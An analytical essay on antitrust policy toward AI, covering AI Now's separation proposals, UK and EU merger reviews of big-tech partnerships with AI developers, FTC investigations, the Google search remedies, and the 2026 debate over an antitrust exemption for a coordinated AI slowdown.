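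When an interviewer asked what regulators should look for in AI mergers, Sarah Myers West named acquisitions made to obtain data and "unusual business arrangements through provision of compute credits" that fall outside the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. An earlier FTC study found that five large technology companies had completed 616 deals in the 2010s that they did not have to report, 94 of which were above the law's size threshold. Those 94 deals show that exemptions, as well as size, affect whether a deal must be reported, but they don't show that the companies designed the deals to qualify for exemptions.

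Myers West credited the enforcement agencies with a "very assertive and muscular stance", but repeated her complaint about whack-a-mole enforcement. She said large companies simply set aside money for fines. She expected little from Congress before the election and thought the most likely improvement was more resources for the agencies.

Her most useful point was that the large companies' control of "crucial paths to market" is an undercovered antitrust issue. She said it explained why Mistral, a French AI developer, had made a deal with Microsoft. The FTC staff later found that developers wanted partnerships partly to reach business customers, and the parity terms show what a developer might have to give in exchange. But Mistral was a poor example of dependence, because two months before the interview the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had decided that Microsoft could not "materially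 influence" Mistral's commercial policy, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### Reviews in Britain and Europe

AI Now's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, criticised officials in this period for often expressing concern about AI deals but rarely taking enforcement action. The joint statement of 23 July 2024 fits that description. In it, the competition chiefs of the FTC, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and the CMA warned that a few companies could control the chips, compute and data that AI needs, and that large companies could use partnerships to steer the market in their favour. They endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice. They did not promise any cases, and each authority kept the right to make its own decisions under its own law.

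The CMA went further than the others in testing whether merger law applied to the deals. British law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, actual control of that policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that raises an investor to a higher level if the target has enough sales or market share in the UK. Five of its reviews had ended by March 2025.

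| Deal | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: not reviewable | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | No realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: not reviewable | Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: not reviewable | No material influence |
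| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: not reviewable | No move to a higher level of control |

The CMA took about 15 months to reach its OpenAI decision. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained actual control since. The 2019 investment was too old to review, and the later ones had not changed the level of control, so the CMA had no merger to examine. This reasoning is essentially the defence that AI Now attributes to Microsoft. The CMA also said that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

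Mistral's contract had no exclusivity or lock-in terms that limited its freedom to work with other cloud companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control Rules to AI Partnerships*. AI Now can reasonably count the OpenAI decision as a gap in the law, but in the Mistral case the CMA looked for the kind of dependence that Myers West describes and did not find it.

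Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and agreed to pay $650 million in licence fees without buying the company, a deal Fortune (2024) called a "reverse acqui-hire". The CMA decided that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without other assets, according to TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*. It cleared the deal, but companies can no longer assume that such deals escape British review.

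The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a takeover, so it saw no need for a formal merger investigation. None of these authorities blocked a partnership or made the companies change one. The scrutiny may still have had some effect, since Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while several of the authorities were examining the deal.

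The cloud investigations have more potential because regulators can act without finding that a merger took place. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant power in the UK cloud market and that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for rival clouds to compete. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for their conduct in advance. In 2023, Myers West had asked the US Senate for advance rules of this general kind.

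*The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the CMA has since opened such an investigation into Microsoft's business software and was receiving responses by June 2026. In October the CMA was concerned that Microsoft made switching too difficult for customers, according to *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog* (Hale, 2026) notes that the case could end in a designation. The investigation covers products such as Office, one of the paths to market that Myers West thought regulators were neglecting.

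The European Commission opened investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on large platforms. It aimed to finish both in about a year. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the act's rules suit cloud computing. These inquiries weaken AI Now's charge of inaction, but they concern the cloud and software markets as a whole and would not by themselves undo an AI partnership.

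### The FTC under Ferguson

The FTC's most relevant open matter is a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which began in late 2024 and covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI. Ferguson continued it after becoming chair, and in early 2026 the agency was seeking information from Microsoft's competitors. It has not announced a lawsuit or an end to the investigation. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that US technology leaders were still asking regulators to act in October 2026, and that many said in a survey that they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees. A survey can't prove a violation, but the complaint resembles the one about restrictive licences that Vipra and Myers West raised with the FTC in 2023.

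The agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, as Constantin reported in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026). Unlike the 2024 study, this inquiry examines whether companies broke the law. It began in the summer of 2026 and concerns the risks of their technology to consumers, so it does not continue the work on partnerships.

At a conference in Aspen in August 2026, Ferguson called competition among AI model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited the near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. He said the greater danger lay in chips, power and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze the developers that depended on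 it, or a company could buy control of a bottleneck.

Some AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow development. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time.

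Frequent releases are decent evidence that the partnerships have not stopped developers from competing, but they provide little information about who collects the profits or whether a new developer could start without a hyperscaler's help. Ferguson and Myers West agree that the main danger lies in the inputs to AI models, but Ferguson did not name the cloud as one of those inputs. The cloud and chip businesses overlap, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips and rent them out through their own data centres. An FTC investigation of bottlenecks in chips and construction could easily lead back to the three cloud companies it studied in 2024.

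## Proposals to separate cloud, chip and model companies

Merger review applies only to deals, so regulators can't use it against a company such as Google for building its own chips, cloud and models. Myers West and her colleagues want structural separation, a rule that bars a company at one layer of an industry from owning or operating a business at another. Congress imposed such a rule on railroads in 1906, forbidding them to carry most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more or leave them short of wagons.

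### The 2023 and 2025 lists

In their 2023 primer on compute, Vipra and Myers West listed seven possible antitrust measures for the AI stack. The AI Now Institute published a more detailed list in the roadmap of its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, which overlaps with the first list but goes further on ownership and deals. Both lists cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build applications on.

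| Problem | 2023 list | 2025 roadmap | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies can favour their own models | Separate model development from cloud | Keep cloud companies out of foundation models; make Big Tech companies divest their clouds | Yes, for an industry-wide rule |
| A cloud company's own chips tie developers to its cloud | Separate cloud from chip design | No specific measure | Yes, for an industry-wide rule |
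| Nvidia's software keeps developers on Nvidia's chips | Separate hardware from software, or require interoperability | No specific measure | Yes, unless an agency wins a case against Nvidia |
| Suppliers can treat customers unequally | Non-discrimination duties; marketplace rules | Conduct rules for cloud and model companies | Mostly |
| Large companies gain influence through deals | Early merger enforcement | Advance review, limits or a ban on hyperscaler partnerships; no investment by chip designers in AI developers | Not for acquisitions, but yes for a ban |
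| Companies abuse their position | Cases over bundling and restrictive licences | Private antitrust lawsuits | No |

A start-up might rent servers from Google to train a competitor to Google's Gemini models. Google would then set the start-up's price and decide how soon it gets the newest chips. A non-discrimination rule would let Google keep both its cloud and model businesses but require it to serve the start-up on the same terms as similar customers. Separating them would remove Google's reason to treat the start-up worse.

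The non-discrimination rule is easier to introduce than separation but harder to enforce. A start-up spending $1 million a year can't expect the same price per chip as OpenAI, so regulators would have to decide which discounts reflect order size and which reward a partner. To enforce separation, they would mostly have to check who owns what.

Nvidia's power depends partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to write programs for its chips. Those programs are hard to move to other chips, so a customer may stay with Nvidia even when a rival is cheaper. AI Now's 2025 list has no remedy for this, which is odd because Nvidia was a much larger company by then.

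The 2025 conduct rules are more specific than anything in the 2023 list. They would bar a cloud provider from using data it obtained by hosting a customer to build a competing product, and from penalising a customer for competing with it. FTC staff had found a hyperscaler planning to train its own model on its partner's output, which is close to what AI Now wants to ban. But AI Now's wording might not cover a hyperscaler that gets the output through a licence rather than through hosting.

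The antitrust agencies already have the power they need over mergers. The FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, partly because Nvidia could have restricted its rivals' access to Arm's technology. Nvidia gave up the deal in February 2022. AI Now also wants to stop people from sitting on the boards of both a large technology company and an AI start-up, which the Clayton Act already bans when the two companies compete.

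A separation rule for every cloud company would almost certainly have to come from Congress. The FTC's experience with noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor, suggests the agency can't easily write such a rule itself. Vipra and Myers West had recommended banning these agreements to ease the shortage of AI engineers. The FTC issued a ban in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, ruling that the agency had no power to make it.

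AI Now acknowledged that many of its measures might need legislation and suggested trying them in the states first. A state could probably ban some unfair contract terms, but it would struggle to force Microsoft to sell Azure.

### What Myers West asked Congress for

In her December 2023 Senate testimony, which was mainly about algorithmic pricing, Myers West cited the insurer Allstate, which raised premiums by up to 20% for customers whom its system judged willing to pay and by only 5% for others. She asked for a federal privacy law that would limit the data companies collect and keep, since the data makes such pricing possible. She called the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the AMERICA Act instructive but did not ask Congress to pass them. Each bill resembles part of the later roadmap. The roadmap's ban on self-preferencing would work for cloud companies much as the first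 bill would have worked for online platforms, and making Amazon divest its cloud business would resemble the AMERICA Act's forced sales of advertising businesses. Congress passed neither bill before its term ended in January 2025.

In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler also argue that after-the-fact cases can't keep pace with technology markets. Baer once headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission.

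Myers West returned to the Senate in June 2026, this time before the banking committee. She asked for closer oversight of how AI companies finance data centres and for an end to what she called a bailout of the industry, but she did not propose separation. The committee deals with finance, so the omission is probably weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

### What the rules would cost five companies

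AI Now did not publish a company-by-company version of its roadmap. Applied literally, its rules would have roughly these effects.

| Company | What it would have to give up |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure; its roughly 27% of OpenAI; either its own frontier models or AI products such as the assistant in Office |
| Google | Google Cloud; its stake in Anthropic; either Gemini or the AI products it builds on Gemini |
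| Amazon | Amazon Web Services; its stake in Anthropic; either its own models or its other AI products |
| Nvidia | Its investments in OpenAI and other AI developers; its own models, if it keeps selling AI chips |
| OpenAI | Investment from Microsoft and Nvidia; its chip project with Broadcom; its own data centres; possibly ChatGPT |

Some of these losses are less drastic than they look. If Amazon Web Services became an independent company, Amazon's shareholders would receive shares in it or the money from a sale, and customers could keep their contracts. AI Now's rule covers investments in AI developers, so Nvidia could keep its stake in CoreWeave, a cloud company.

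The most damaging proposal would keep foundation model companies out of "other markets related to AI". ChatGPT is an application, which AI Now describes as a separate layer of the stack. If the rule covers ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to sell its models wholesale to companies that serve the public, and would lose the direct access to customers that sets it apart from most other developers. AI Now could fix this by letting model developers sell applications directly while barring them from chips and cloud.

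The definition of a cloud company also needs refining. Anthropic and SpaceX both develop models and now have small cloud businesses. A rule without a size threshold would force Anthropic to choose between its models and its new cloud business, even though a developer with its own data centres is less dependent on the hyperscalers. A threshold would solve this problem but lead to disputes over where to set it.

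The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into the same four layers as AI Now. They also recommend separation and non-discrimination rules, along with public options, meaning computing that the government provides. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington, has argued for regulating cloud computing as a utility. These plans come from a small community of scholars and advocates, so their agreement is not strong evidence that separation would work.

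### Whether integration lowers costs

The standard economic argument for vertical integration is that it replaces several profit margins with one. If a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer each add a margin, the customer pays all three. A single company that owns every layer can charge less and still earn more, because the lower price attracts more customers. It can also design the layers together, as Google does when it builds chips to suit its own models.

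Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed the evidence across many industries in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) and concluded that vertical integration usually benefits consumers as well as companies, often even in concentrated industries. Several US states forced vertical separation by barring oil refiners from running their own petrol stations. Michael Vita, an economist at the FTC, found in 2000 that these laws had raised petrol prices by two to three cents a gallon.

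Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton replied to this literature in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (2021). They found mixed results in more recent studies and saw no basis for presuming vertical mergers are good for competition. Petrol is also a poor guide to AI in one respect, because a hyperscaler can learn a lot about how to make a better product by supplying an AI developer, while a refiner learns nothing of the kind by supplying someone else's station. Still, the evidence on costs is good enough that supporters of separation should have to show which harms would outweigh them, and AI Now has not published an estimate.

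The argument about capital is harder to answer. Myers West told the banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. If hyperscalers were banned from investing in AI developers, the developers could still rent those data centres, but they would have to raise the money elsewhere.

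If hyperscalers can't invest in AI developers, some of the replacement money would probably come from private lenders. Myers West warned the same committee that private credit was opaque, that special-purpose companies kept debt off the technology companies' balance sheets, and that losses could reach workers' pensions. AI Now's list of competition measures doesn't include a replacement for the hyperscalers' money.

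Public computing, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest, could replace part of it, though only a small part at current prices. It might also still depend on the large cloud companies. Vipra and Myers West pointed out in 2023 that a proposed national computing resource for researchers would probably need a contract with one of them.

### What happened when the government tried this on Google

The Justice Department briefly sought a version of AI Now's partnership ban. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers that might compete with its search engine, including Anthropic, and to bar it from buying more.

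Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. This is probably the best published argument that developers need hyperscaler capital, because Anthropic had several investors and still thought that losing one would hurt. Anthropic also had an interest in protecting its share price.

The department dropped the forced sale in March 2025, saying that a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. AI Now still counted the original request as a sign that officials had recognised the need for bold action, but its withdrawal is better evidence of how quickly such a measure loses support once an AI developer objects. Anthropic's complaint was reasonable, because a ban on Google alone would have left OpenAI's partnership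 with Microsoft untouched. A rule for all hyperscalers would avoid that unfairness, but it would make funding scarcer for every developer.

Judge Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He thought the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the contracts that broke the law. He also gave weight to AI chatbots, which had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. A second federal judge found that Google had illegal monopolies in advertising technology. Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that neither judge broke up the company.

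Google lost both cases but kept its businesses, which makes a court-ordered separation of cloud and model businesses look less likely. An agency would first have to prove a violation and then persuade a judge that owning both businesses had made the violation possible. Competition among AI developers would count against a breakup, as it did in the search case. Myers West's preference for legislation therefore looks sensible, though Congress has shown little sign of passing any.

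### Whether separation would make AI safer

Vipra and Myers West said in 2023 that separating models from cloud would make clear which company was responsible for the safety, security, design and data choices behind a model. They also said it would remove the incentives behind toxic competition among cloud companies.

The claim about responsibility is plausible for partnerships. If a model hosted on Azure helps someone commit a crime, OpenAI may blame Microsoft's filters and Microsoft may blame OpenAI's training. But when Google trains Gemini, runs it in its own data centres and puts it in Gmail, Google is clearly the responsible company. Separation would split Google into two or three companies that could blame each other. Congress could assign safety duties to each layer without changing its ownership, and separation without such duties might make responsibility less clear.

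The claim about racing is harder to judge. In her June 2026 testimony, Myers West again linked the race to concentration, saying that both had pushed companies to borrow heavily for very large models. The opposite worry is that more developers would speed up the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In this model, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster because each team has more rivals to beat.

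The model assumes that the first team wins almost everything, which may be wrong, and it doesn't include a cloud company that needs customers for its data centres. The effect of AI Now's plan would also depend on which parts became law, so the plan as a whole is neither pro-race nor anti-race. Non-discrimination rules would make it easier to start an AI company, so they could add competitors to the race. A ban on hyperscaler investment would take money away from developers and probably slow them down, at least for a while. Keeping cloud companies out of foundation models could reduce the number of developers if Google closed its model business, or leave it unchanged if Google sold it.

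### The request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue that competition was making AI less safe. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that employees wanted Washington's help with a plan to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei acknowledged that this raised an antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least make them possible.

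The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, Law360 reported. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

An agreement between competitors to produce less is normally illegal, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding among its members would endanger public safety. Companies can agree on technical safety standards with less legal risk, but an agreement to delay better models looks much more like a limit on output.

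Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the companies had already illegally agreed to slow down. They said they did not object to a company slowing down on its own. AI Now's roadmap recommends private antitrust lawsuits against AI companies, and this case shows that plaintiffs can use them against a safety measure as well as an abuse of power. The case also helps explain why the companies want an exemption from Congress, since a promise by the FTC or the Justice Department not to sue would not stop private plaintiffs.

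Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether existing law was already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. If so, a narrow agreement on testing might need only agency guidance. A general slowdown would be much harder to defend without new legislation.

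Myers West does not appear to have taken a public position on the exemption. She discussed AI regulation with Jennifer Huddleston on C-SPAN on 8 October, but the summary in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press* does not mention the exemption. Her colleagues made more closely related comments in September. Kak told CNBC that the country needed a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the AI Now Institute. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at the institute, described the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards.

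Both comments suggest that AI Now would distrust a slowdown run by the companies, but neither addresses antitrust law. Myers West's argument could support either allowing or forbidding the companies to agree on one. If a few dominant companies are racing recklessly, letting them agree to stop might reduce the danger, but it would also give them a legal way to decide together how fast everyone else's technology improves. A slowdown that Congress ordered and a regulator enforced would fit her views better, and it would not require the companies to agree with one another.
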